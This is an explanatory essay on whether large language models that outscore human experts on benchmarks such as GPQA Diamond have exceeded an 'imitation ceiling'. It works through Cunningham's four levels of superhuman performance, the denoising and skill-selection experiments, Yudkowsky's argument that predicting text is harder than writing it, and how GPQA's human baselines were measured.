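# Whether beating human experts on benchmarks shows that AI has exceeded the imitation ceiling

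## What is the imitation ceiling, and which humans would an AI have to beat to exceed it?

The imitation ceiling is the supposed upper limit on the ability of a system that learns by copying or predicting human output. People apply the idea mainly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. A model that learned everything from human writing might learn to write as well as people do, but it is hard to see where it would learn to think better than they do.

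Recent results appear to conflict with this idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes leading systems that pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions as well as specialists in the subject. Whether such results exceed the ceiling depends on how the models acquired their ability and which people they matched or outscored.

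### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths (the "weights") can change. The model gains its abilities through training, in which a program feeds it examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Developers train the model in stages, and each stage has its own measure of error, which matters for the imitation ceiling.

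The first stage is pretraining on a very large body of mostly human writing. The model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty over all the text is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often writers continue such passages with each token. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so if nine writers in ten finish a sentence with a popular mistake, the best possible predictor gives that mistake a probability of 90%.

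Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer questions. Developers therefore tune it to predict good responses that paid writers compose for sample instructions. The model thus learns to imitate a smaller group of people than in pretraining. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, an essay this section draws on heavily, notes that most of these writers are not experts, so a model tuned to resemble them may make less use of the niche knowledge in expert writing.

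Developers next tune the model on human ratings. People compare answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second model to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains that developers use this method because many goals are easy for people to judge but hard to write down as an exact formula. Tuning on ratings shifts the target a little, from what people write to what they approve of. The shift matters because most of us can recognise a good essay that we could not have written.

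The last stage, outcome training (technically called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), rewards a model for a checked result, such as a correct final answer or code that passes its tests, whether or not a person would have reached it the same way. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes whatever led to the successes more likely. AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, shows how far this can reduce the share of human material in training. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

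According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in AI capabilities since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training (everything after pretraining) and from extra computing power at the time of use, while earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining. "Trained on human text" is therefore a fair description of how a current model starts out, but not of the whole process.

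### The argument for a ceiling

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes like this:

1. Pretraining and tuning on examples reward a model only for matching what people write, and tuning on ratings rewards it only for producing what people approve.
2. People cannot write down reasoning better than the best they are capable of, and cannot reliably approve reasoning whose merit they do not see.
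3. A model improves only in the ways that its training rewards.
4. So a model trained in these ways will level off at or near the human level.

Some AI researchers share this worry. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. They write that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. New theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people currently understand, so existing human data cannot contain them. Training on human ratings is also limiting, because a system cannot discover a better strategy if the rater underrates it. In Silver and Sutton's thought experiment, an agent trained on human reasoning and expert answers from 5,000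 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on those from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from the first explanation to the second by testing ideas against the world, which a system that only imitates them does not do.

The cleanest experiment on the imitation ceiling comes from Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained to replicate it. They compared two networks of the same design. They trained one to predict expert players' moves, while the other, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself, with the winner as the training signal. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24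 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the gain to a method no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge.

So a program that is better at predicting good players' moves is not necessarily better at playing. Another program in the same paper, AlphaGo Master, used human games and hand-built features, went on to learn by self-play, and beat the strongest professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11, so starting from human games may have made Master weaker, but it did not hold Master at the human level. If there is a ceiling, it applies to imitation as a training method, and a system that starts with imitation can exceed it once it learns from outcomes instead. It is less clear how far this applies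 beyond Go, which has exact rules and an undisputed winner. Silver and Sutton concede that systems of this kind never made the leap from closed problems to open-ended ones.

A different objection to premise 2 does not depend on outcome training. People write down a good deal that they do not understand. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who spent years in the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws of their motion. A model trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more accurately it predicted where Mars would be, so training would favour whatever inside the model captured the motion of Mars, even though Brahe could not have explained that motion himself. The best way to predict his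 writing would therefore be to understand something he did not.

I find this convincing in principle, because the loss function rewards accurate prediction whether or not any human understood the material. But it leaves open whether any actual model learns this way. The page says that modern language models do not seem quite capable of it, and cites studies in which models trained on orbital paths failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. A later note mentions early signs of novel mathematical work.

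Premise 1 doesn't apply to outcome training, because the reward no longer depends on what people write or approve. People still play a part, though. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that they usually design the checkers, and that superhuman performance will eventually require training in settings where people may not know the correct solutions. But a checker limits a model much less than an answer key does, because a program can confirm that a proof is valid, or that code runs faster, without anyone having known the proof or the code beforehand. The argument for a ceiling is therefore strongest for models that have only had pretraining, and weakest for outcome-trained models in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check.

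AI safety researchers care whether an ability comes from imitation or from outcome training because the source affects how dangerous the ability is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, but this is much less reassuring if a model's abilities come from outcome training. A ceiling would also slow progress near the level of the best people and leave human experts able to check most of what a model produces. Models could still do harm below the ceiling, since giving everyone access to what specialists already know can help the wrong people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

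### Four meanings of "better than humans"

Cunningham distinguishes four senses in which a model can be superhuman on a test, depending on which humans it is compared with. Let *a*(*q*) be the correct answer to a question *q*, *m*(*q*) the model's answer, and *hᵢ*(*q*) the answer of person *i* in a group of *n* people. The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct one, and E is the average over the questions on the test. The model is superhuman in a given sense if its error, E[(*a* − *m*)²], is no larger than the corresponding quantity in the right-hand column.

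| Level | Whose error the model must match or beat | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weak | The average person's | (1/*n*) Σᵢ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |
| 2. Medium | That of the group's averaged answer | E[(*a* − (1/*n*) Σᵢ *hᵢ*)²] |
| 3. Strong | The best single person's | minᵢ E[(*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |
| 4. Super-strong | That of the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (*a* − *hᵢ*)²] |

(As printed in the essay, the super-strong formula lacks an absolute value and would pick out the wrong person. The version in the table follows Cunningham's description in words.)

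The strong and super-strong levels differ only in where the minimum is taken. At the strong level, the AI's opponent is the person who performed best over the whole test. At the super-strong level, the opponent is chosen again for each question, as whoever came closest to the right answer. This second opponent is a composite rather than a real person, and is at least as accurate as any member of the group.

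The medium and strong levels have no fixed order. Take two people who estimate the weights of crates. If one always guesses 10 kg too low and the other 10 kg too high, their averaged answer is exactly right every time, while the better of the two still has a squared error of 100. Here the averaged answer is the harder opponent. Now let one of them always be right and the other always guess 30 kg too high. The average is off by 15 kg, a squared error of 225, and the best person's error is zero. Averaging helps when people err in different directions, and it hurts when it dilutes someone who knows with someone who does not. (The first pair also shows that the averaged answer can beat the super-strong composite, since neither person was ever closer than 10 kg.)

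Cunningham considers it clear that imitation can easily reach the weak, medium and strong levels by averaging out noise and combining different people's expertise. Cunningham regards the super-strong level as the interesting one. Reaching it takes something more, and the essay offers three candidate mechanisms.

The choice of group matters as much as the choice of formula. Cunningham's essay quotes scores on MATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) made up of difficult mathematics problems. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%, and the best model at the time of the essay scored 84%. One could truthfully have reported that AI had doubled the human score or that it had failed to reach it, depending on whose score was used. Models have long since improved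 on that result, but the ambiguity remains. A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people got under particular conditions, and it is only informative to the extent that both are described.

No model can reach the super-strong level on tests where people's judgment defines the correct answer, such as what a sentence means to ordinary readers, because nobody can be more right than the people who set the standard. A model that outscores the human baseline on such a test has either been more consistent than individual people or beaten amateurs on an answer key that experts wrote. Whether there was a dog in front of the camera when a photograph was taken doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, but most benchmarks take their answers from human labels, so a model that correctly spotted a dog the labellers had missed would lose a mark.

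### Three specialists and a model that copies them

A hypothetical example shows how much of a lead over experts can come from knowledge alone. A physicist, a chemist and a biologist take the same exam, which has equal numbers of questions from their three fields. Each correctly answers 90% of the questions in their own field and 30% of those in the other two, and their errors are independent. A model that also takes the exam has learned to answer each question exactly as the expert in that field would, mistakes included.

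| | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 90% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Chemist | 30% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Biologist | 30% | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| Model that copies the right specialist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| At least two of the three people right | 46.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| At least one of the three people right | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.1% |

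The model beats every expert by 40 points. It has not improved on the right specialist's answer to a single question.

The two bottom rows follow from the errors being independent. On any question, the specialist is wrong with probability 0.1 and each of the two outsiders with probability 0.7, so all three are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The pooled human score, which is the share of questions that at least one person in the group answered correctly, is therefore 95.1%. Two or more people are right on 46.8% of questions, the sum of the cases where all three are right (8.1%), where the specialist and just one outsider are right (37.8%), and where only the two outsiders are right (0.9%).

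Cunningham's levels can be applied to questions with right or wrong answers by replacing the averaged answer with a majority vote. The weak bar is then 50%, the medium bar 46.8%, the strong bar 50% and the super-strong bar 95.1%. The vote does worse than each of the voters because two outsiders can outvote the one specialist on every question. This cannot happen with numerical answers, because the error of the average is never larger than the average error. The model exceeds the weak, medium and strong bars by a wide margin and falls 5.1 points short of the super-strong bar.

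This model combines the knowledge of many specialists, but none of its answers is better than the right specialist's. Its breadth is enough to reach the weak level and, on a mixed exam, the strong level. It is usually enough to reach the medium level too, unless people's errors cancel so well that their average beats the specialist. The model cannot pass the super-strong level, and can match it only if the right specialist is always the person whose answer is closest to correct.

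The size of the lead also depends on which fields the exam covers. If it has only physics questions, the model and the physicist both score 90% and the lead disappears. If it covers ten fields instead of three, and is taken by ten specialists with the same pattern of scores, each person scores 36% and the lead grows to 54 points, though the model is no better at physics than before. We should therefore expect a model with broad knowledge to beat experts by a wide margin on a wide-ranging test.

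Superhuman reasoning, by contrast, means reaching correct answers that people with the same knowledge and reasonable time would not reach. In the example, evidence of it would have to come from the 4.9% of questions that all three people missed. A score of 97% would prove that the model had answered some of these, since the other questions account for at most 95.1 points and the remaining 1.9 must come from this group. A score of 92% would not show whether the model had answered any of them, because it might have solved many and missed easier questions, or solved none. Only a question-by-question comparison could settle which.

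Even the 97% would not be enough. A second physicist, as able as the first and with independent errors, would answer 90% of the physics questions that the original three all missed. Those questions were within human ability, but the group was too small to catch its members' mistakes. With two specialists in each field, the pooled human score rises from 95.1% to 99.8%. In a real exam the errors would not be independent, because some questions are hard for everybody, and those questions would be the informative ones.

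Superhuman reasoning can reach all four of Cunningham's levels on the questions where it operates, though a model might have it in one branch of mathematics and still do badly on a general exam. But reaching the super-strong level does not show that a model has superhuman reasoning. That level compares the model with people who each have only their own knowledge, whereas the definition of superhuman reasoning gives them the model's knowledge and time to use it. For example, if a question needs one fact from physics and another from chemistry, all three specialists may fail it and a model that has both facts may get it right, which counts towards the super-strong level. The physicist and the chemist might well have got it right too if they had spent an afternoon working on it together.

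## How far above individual experts can imitation alone take a model?

A model that only copies people can outscore every one of them. In the three-specialist exam, it did this by copying a different person in each field. It can also cancel out people's occasional mistakes, combine facts that different people know, or draw better conclusions than they did from the same observations. These mechanisms affect benchmark scores differently, so the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers is some evidence of where its lead comes from.

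### Cancelling out people's mistakes

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a program then picks one. The program could draw at random in proportion to these probabilities, but usually it first adjusts them with a setting called the temperature, τ. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose a model gives three chess moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.5 the first move rises to 66%, and at 0.1 it rises above 99%. If the original probabilities match how often players in the training data chose each move, a low temperature makes the model almost always play the most popular one.

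Voting can help a great deal. Take 11 experts who answer true-or-false questions, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 such experts it is right about 98% of the time. But if the 11 experts all learned the same mistakes from the same textbook, they are right together or wrong together, and the majority is right 60% of the time, like each of them. Voting can also do harm, because it strengthens whichever answer is more common:

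| Chance that each person is right | Chance that a majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 1% |

A model that gains only from this effect, called denoising, should therefore get nearly every question right that most people get right, but repeat nearly every misconception that most people share. Its lead over individuals should be largest on tests where people know the material but make careless mistakes. It can't solve a question with a right or wrong answer if everybody missed it, because voting can only select an answer that somebody gave.

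Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when denoising lets a model beat the best expert it learned from. If every expert is equally likely to have answered each question, the model never does so at a temperature of 1. A perfect imitator then answers as if it had picked an expert at random, so its average score is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. But if choosing the most common answer to each question scores better than the best expert, the model also beats that expert at any low enough temperature. One expert is enough if that expert's errors are random.

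They tested the idea on chess, using games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. They trained several small networks to predict the next character in a game's written record, without giving them the rules or the board position. Each network was trained only on games between players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500 (a rating estimates a player's strength from past results). The networks then played against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They did not beat their caps at ordinary temperatures, and the network capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

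Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly make sensible moves but each blunders in different places.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose, which fits this explanation. However, the evidence comes from three sets of games and mostly from openings and endgames, because almost every middlegame position is unique. The standard of play was also modest. Even at its best temperature, the network capped at 1000 should lose more often than it wins against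 the weakest Stockfish setting in the experiment.

The paper describes the effect as "just denoising of errors" and says it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability or do novel abstract reasoning.

Denoising can work even when each expert is usually wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with fictional facts, which let the researchers control what each expert knew. They kept the structure of a public database but gave everything in it a fictional name, so that no model could have seen the facts before. Each of their 100 simulated experts believed 20% of the true facts and a random falsehood in place of each of the others. GPT-2, an early language model, learned from the experts' writing and answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. About 20 experts agreed on the truth of any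 given fact, while the other 80 believed many different falsehoods. Real people are much more likely to share the same errors.

### Copying the right specialist

Denoising fails when most people share a mistake, but a model can still do well if the people who know better write more about the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and they derive a condition for it in the case of two writers, *a* and *b*. For a question *x*, let *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) be the writers' expected scores, and let *g*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) be the probabilities that each of them wrote the training text about it. At a temperature of 1, the model can beat both writers only if

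E[(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) × (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))] > 0,

where E is an average over the questions, as before. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to have written more about it.

Suppose a physicist and a chemist each get 90% right in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that each scores 60% on an exam with equal parts of both. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own field, a model that imitates the mixture scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. If each wrote half the text on both fields, the model scores 60%, the same as each expert. If each wrote 80% of the text on the other's field, it scores 42%, worse than either expert.

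Abreu and colleagues divided the facts in their invented world into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. But even in the loosest setting, experts left out 80% of the facts they were sure to get wrong, and people on the internet are less careful than that. Cunningham points out that a model that sounds like a hydrologist on water will also sound like an astrologer on astrology. He expects poor answers on subjects where the most talkative people are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories.

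Selection produces the pattern of scores in the three-specialist exam. The model should also make the same mistakes that specialists make, and do best in fields where experts write a lot in public. Cunningham (2026), in *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, similarly predicts that people will use these models more for popular programming languages than for a company's private one, and more for questions outside their own field, such as a lawyer's medical question.

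### Joining what different people know

Voting and selection both need somebody in the training data to have known the answer. A model can sometimes find an answer that nobody in the data knew, through a mechanism Cunningham calls interpolation. Cunningham's example is in linear algebra, but it also works with ordinary numbers. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* are unknown. Anna has learned that *x* + *y* + *z* = 8 and *x* − *y* + *z* = 4, so she knows that *y* is 2 but cannot separate *x* from *z*. Ben has learned that *x* + *y* + *z* = 8 and *x* + *y* − *z* = 6, so he knows that *z* is 1 but cannot separate *x* from *y*. Neither can work out *x* − *y* − *z*. A model that learned from both of them can work out that *x* is 5, so *x* − *y* − *z* is 2.

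Abreu and colleagues tested a verbal version, which they call skill generalisation. Suppose a music historian knows which town a composer was born in, and a geographer knows which river runs through that town. Neither expert alone can say which river runs through the composer's birthplace. The researchers trained a language model with a billion parameters (adjustable weights) on single facts from the invented world and on up to 80,000 two-step facts, where one expert knew both halves. They then asked it two-step questions where each half was known to a different expert.

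The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple statistical associations. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the middle step before answering (the town, in the example), it got more than 60%. It knew almost all the single facts throughout, so when it had to answer directly, it failed about two-thirds of the time to combine two facts it knew. Writing down the middle step made the task easier by turning the problem back into selection, as the researchers note, because some expert knows each step.

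Still, no single expert could have given this answer, so it is the best demonstration that imitation can take a model beyond what any individual knows. It doesn't show superhuman reasoning, because a person who had both facts could answer too. On a benchmark, a model combining knowledge this way would correctly answer questions that every expert in the group missed, mostly ones that split into parts familiar to different specialists. It should lose most of its lead if the specialists could talk to each other.

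Abreu and colleagues add that their framework does not cover what they call skill discovery. All three of their mechanisms start from what people in the data already know or can do, and none explains how a model would find a method that nobody had.

Cunningham found few convincing examples from real models in 2023. GPT-3 did fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text, so it could presumably answer some questions in Catalan whose answers no Catalan speaker knows. Models could also write a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular television episode, which arguably no person could do without help. But Cunningham had not found a clear-cut question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

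### Different priors and tacit knowledge

People can draw different conclusions from the same data because they start with different assumptions, or priors, about what patterns to expect. A model's priors differ from ours, and in some cases they may be better. The example of Tycho Brahe's planetary records depends on the model having better priors, since it would have to find a pattern that Brahe missed. Cunningham cited research going back to the 1950s in which simple statistical formulas outdid experts at clinical judgments based on a few measurements, but knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people through better priors. It is also much easier to find patterns in data with a few variables than in the text of the internet.

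If a model did learn something that no expert knows, an ordinary benchmark might miss it. For example, a model might have found a regularity in the motion of Venus that no astronomer knows. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it may give the answer an astronomer would give, because that is how people answer such questions. But if it is given the start of an observer's log entry for that date, it may predict the true position, because that is what observers record. Cunningham argues that the wording determines which kind of text the model is continuing. Benchmarks mostly use direct questions, so a model's score could stay near the experts' even when it had learned something they did not know. Such knowledge would be easier to see in forecasts of new measurements.

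The last mechanism uses tacit knowledge, which people apply in their judgments but cannot put into words. It lets people recognise a good essay that they could not have written. A model that has learned to predict such judgments can score thousands of candidates and keep the best. Cunningham mentions a model tuned on people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. Cunningham notes that the comparison was not quite fair, because the people who wrote the summaries do not seem to have had an incentive to meet the raters' criteria.

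A model that learns what people prefer and optimizes for it should win contests that people judge by preference, such as those for persuasive or attractive writing, but gain much less on questions with a fixed correct answer. Whether this is still imitation is debatable, because the model copies human judgment but uses it to search for output that scores higher than anything people wrote.

### The argument that predicting text is harder than writing it

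The mechanisms so far explain how a model could get somewhat ahead of its sources. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues more generally that training on human text sets no upper limit on a model's ability. (GPTs are the family of models behind ChatGPT.) The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer of such a list only has to multiply 83 by 97 to get 8051, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8051 first and has to find its factors to predict what follows. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A model that managed it would get a lower penalty in pretraining than one that guessed, so pretraining rewards an ability that the writer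 never needed.

Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write, as Brahe's journal was. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper may take a better understanding of the subject than its authors had when they began. A writer may spend hours on a passage that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Human error in the text does not necessarily limit the model's ability. An actress who can predict and act out your exact mistakes is not as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being a human.

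Yudkowsky did not claim that GPTs had mastered this task, and said they obviously would not factor large numbers. His argument shows that the fact that people wrote the training text does not imply that the model cannot become more intelligent than people. The two most detailed critics in the comments, Paul Christiano and Jan Kulveit, both accept this but question how much we can learn from it about any actual model.

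Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offers an analogy with a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random wins a third of its games. So if a trained program wins a third of its games, we can't judge how clever it is from the difficulty of perfect play. Similarly, a model can lower its penalty a great deal by learning grammar, common facts and ordinary arguments, without learning to factor a large number.

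Kulveit adds that a model has limited capacity and will tend to use it where it can reduce the penalty for the least capacity. An incentive to predict something is also little evidence of the ability to do so, as with people who try to predict winning lottery numbers. The easiest way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to copy the process that produced them, and random mistakes are hardly worth trying to predict. Kulveit also points out that human brains learn partly by predicting sensory input, a task that also has no upper limit of difficulty, yet human intelligence remains limited. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a similar comparison between brains and AI models.

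Christiano also proposes a test of how much a model depends on copying human thought. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better predictions, part of the model's ability comes from repeating steps it learned from people. Abreu and colleagues' two-step questions are a small instance of this test, in which the written step nearly doubled the score. Christiano expected a mixed result in general, since a model also has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack.

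Another commenter, titotal, asked what would happen if a future GPT learned from every human chess game, with games by computers removed. titotal argued that it would learn how people play and that Stockfish would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that some records name the winner before the moves, so telling a good enough predictor that White wins could make it play at a superhuman level. titotal thought this would still be matching patterns in human games. The chess results in *Transcendence*, published a year later, look more like titotal's prediction, since the gains stopped at a rating of around 1500. But those networks were very small, with 50 million parameters, so the results don't show what a much better predictor would do.

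### Which of the four levels imitation has reached

Imitation reaches Cunningham's weak and medium levels almost automatically, because a model at low temperature gives roughly the group's majority answer. The chess experiment also supports the strong level. No player in the training data was rated above the cap, so a network that finished well above it played better than the best individual it learned from. Those players were weak, but selection can also lift a model above the best individual expert on a mixed exam.

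Voting and selection cannot pass the super-strong level on questions with right or wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues' model did pass it on two-step questions, but these were about an invented world and were chosen so that no expert knew both halves. For real questions, Cunningham wrote in 2026 that models trained on human judgment can answer up to the limits of human expertise and rarely beyond, with the transcendence research as the exception. In the same essay, Cunningham attributes the many recent discoveries by language models to training against the real world, which includes outcome training.

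None of the experiments on imitation has produced a correct answer that specialists would miss even after pooling what they know. But Yudkowsky's argument means we cannot rule out such an answer just because people wrote the training data.

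## What do scores above PhD experts on science questions show?

The experiments on imitation used small models, chess games and invented facts. Commercial models are also tested on exams written by scientists, and on the best known, GPQA, they now score far above people with PhDs in the subject. In the three-specialist exam, a model could win by 40 points because each expert had to answer questions from two unfamiliar fields. GPQA's experts answered questions only in their own field, so that explanation doesn't apply, at least not in the same form.

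### How GPQA's makers tested the experts

The main set of GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark) has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Specialists wrote the questions, then two other experts in the same field and three skilled people from outside it tried to answer each one. According to *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), the experts got 65% right. The outsiders got 34%, although they could search the web and spent over 30 minutes on average.

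Many descriptions of GPQA also quote an expert score of 74%, but no group of experts scored that high. When an expert's answer differs from the key, either the expert or the question may be at fault. The GPQA paper reports that in about a quarter of these disagreements, the expert afterwards explained what he or she did wrong. Counting those answers as agreement with the key adds about 9 points to the experts' actual score of 65%. The 74% is therefore best read as an estimate of the share of questions with a sound answer, which leaves up to 26% in doubt.

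Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a cleaner subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if most of the outsiders got it wrong and either both experts got it right, or one did and the other made a mistake they could later identify. This rule removes many faulty questions, but it also largely determines the score of the experts who did the checking, because questions were selected partly on whether those experts got them right.

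The selection can also change the score of an expert who has never seen the questions. Suppose any given expert has a 90% chance of getting each question right in one half of the set and a 40% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two experts would both succeed on 81% of the first half and 16% of the second, so 84% of the questions that pass would come from the first half. A third expert would then average 82% on the questions that pass. But the rule also removes questions that outsiders find easy, which would lower the expert's score, since experts presumably find most of those easy too. We can't tell from the rule alone whether a new expert should score above or below 65% on Diamond.

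The 65% figure often appears beside Diamond scores anyway. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives it as the experts' accuracy on the 198 Diamond questions, but it comes from all the questions the makers collected, before filtering. A fair comparison requires testing new experts on the same questions the models answered.

### From 39% to 96%

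GPT-4, the leading model when GPQA came out, scored 39%, only a little better than the outsiders. GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, reached 50.6% on Diamond. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a score of 77.3% for o1. OpenAI had recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and it announced that o1 was the first model to outscore them.

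A chart in the announcement gives the experts' score as 69.7%, which fits the "just under 70%" in press coverage quoted by Human Progress. But OpenAI did not say there how many experts took part, how long they had, what they earned for a right answer, or whether each of them kept to one field. A physicist who had to answer chemistry questions would have lowered the average. With only 198 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points if the experts answered each question once. So o1 did improve on GPT-4o, but its lead of about 8 points over the experts is weak evidence that it was better than a well-matched, well-motivated specialist. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was only more proficient "in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

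That doubt matters much less now. In *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model scored 96.0%, and Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% in its own run.

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled outsiders with web access | GPQA before the Diamond selection | 34% |
| GPT-4 | GPQA | 39% |
| Experts in the field | All questions collected | 65% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Diamond | 50.6% |
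| OpenAI's recruits with PhDs (2024) | Diamond | 69.7% |
| o1 (2024) | Diamond | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Diamond | 96.0% |

GPT-6 Astra scores about 26 points higher than the experts OpenAI recruited. Even if better pay, more time and stricter matching by field had raised the experts' score by 15 points, the model would still lead by about 11. The best models very probably now answer such questions more accurately than a typical PhD holder in the field.

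Differences between the best models mean little, however. A score of 96% leaves about eight wrong answers. The six models in OpenAI's table, from three companies, all score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of seven questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, another independent results page, says the evaluator no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

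Some of the last few points may also depend on errors in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for questions on which better models do worse, using a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. It flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it could analyse. Weak models answered these almost at random, while strong models agreed on an option that the key marks as wrong. The paper treats the key as correct and suggests that the wrong options may mislead people and models who know a little. But a wrong key would produce the same pattern, and only a specialist could tell which explanation is right. If the key is wrong, a model can score the point only by predicting the question writer's mistake, so the highest scores might reflect imitation rather than better science.

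### Breadth within a single science

Each of GPQA's own validators worked in one field, so breadth across physics, chemistry and biology can't explain why models beat them. But breadth within a field might, because a field like chemistry contains many specialties. Someone who synthesises organic molecules may know little about the spectra of metal complexes, and even two people in the same specialty know different things.

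The narrowness of each expert's knowledge could in principle explain the whole gap between OpenAI's recruits and GPT-6 Astra, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chemistry test has equal numbers of questions from ten specialties, and each chemist gets 95% right in their own specialty and 67% in the other nine. Each chemist would score about 70% overall, close to OpenAI's recruits. A model that copied the relevant specialist's answer to every question would score 95%, close to GPT-6 Astra, without improving on anyone's answer. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing the model with experts who answer questions only in their own specialty.

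For every question in Diamond, the writer knew the answer and at least one other expert found it. The pooled score for writers and validators is therefore 100% by construction, so no model can pass Cunningham's super-strong level on this test. A high score also cannot show superhuman reasoning, because people have already reached every answer in the key.

A perfect score on GPQA would still be impressive, since no single person could be expected to get one. It would show that a model matches the relevant specialist almost every time, which is more than most people expected of a text predictor. At the top of the scale, GPQA measures how rarely a model falls short of the specialists who could answer each question.

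### How much of it is recall?

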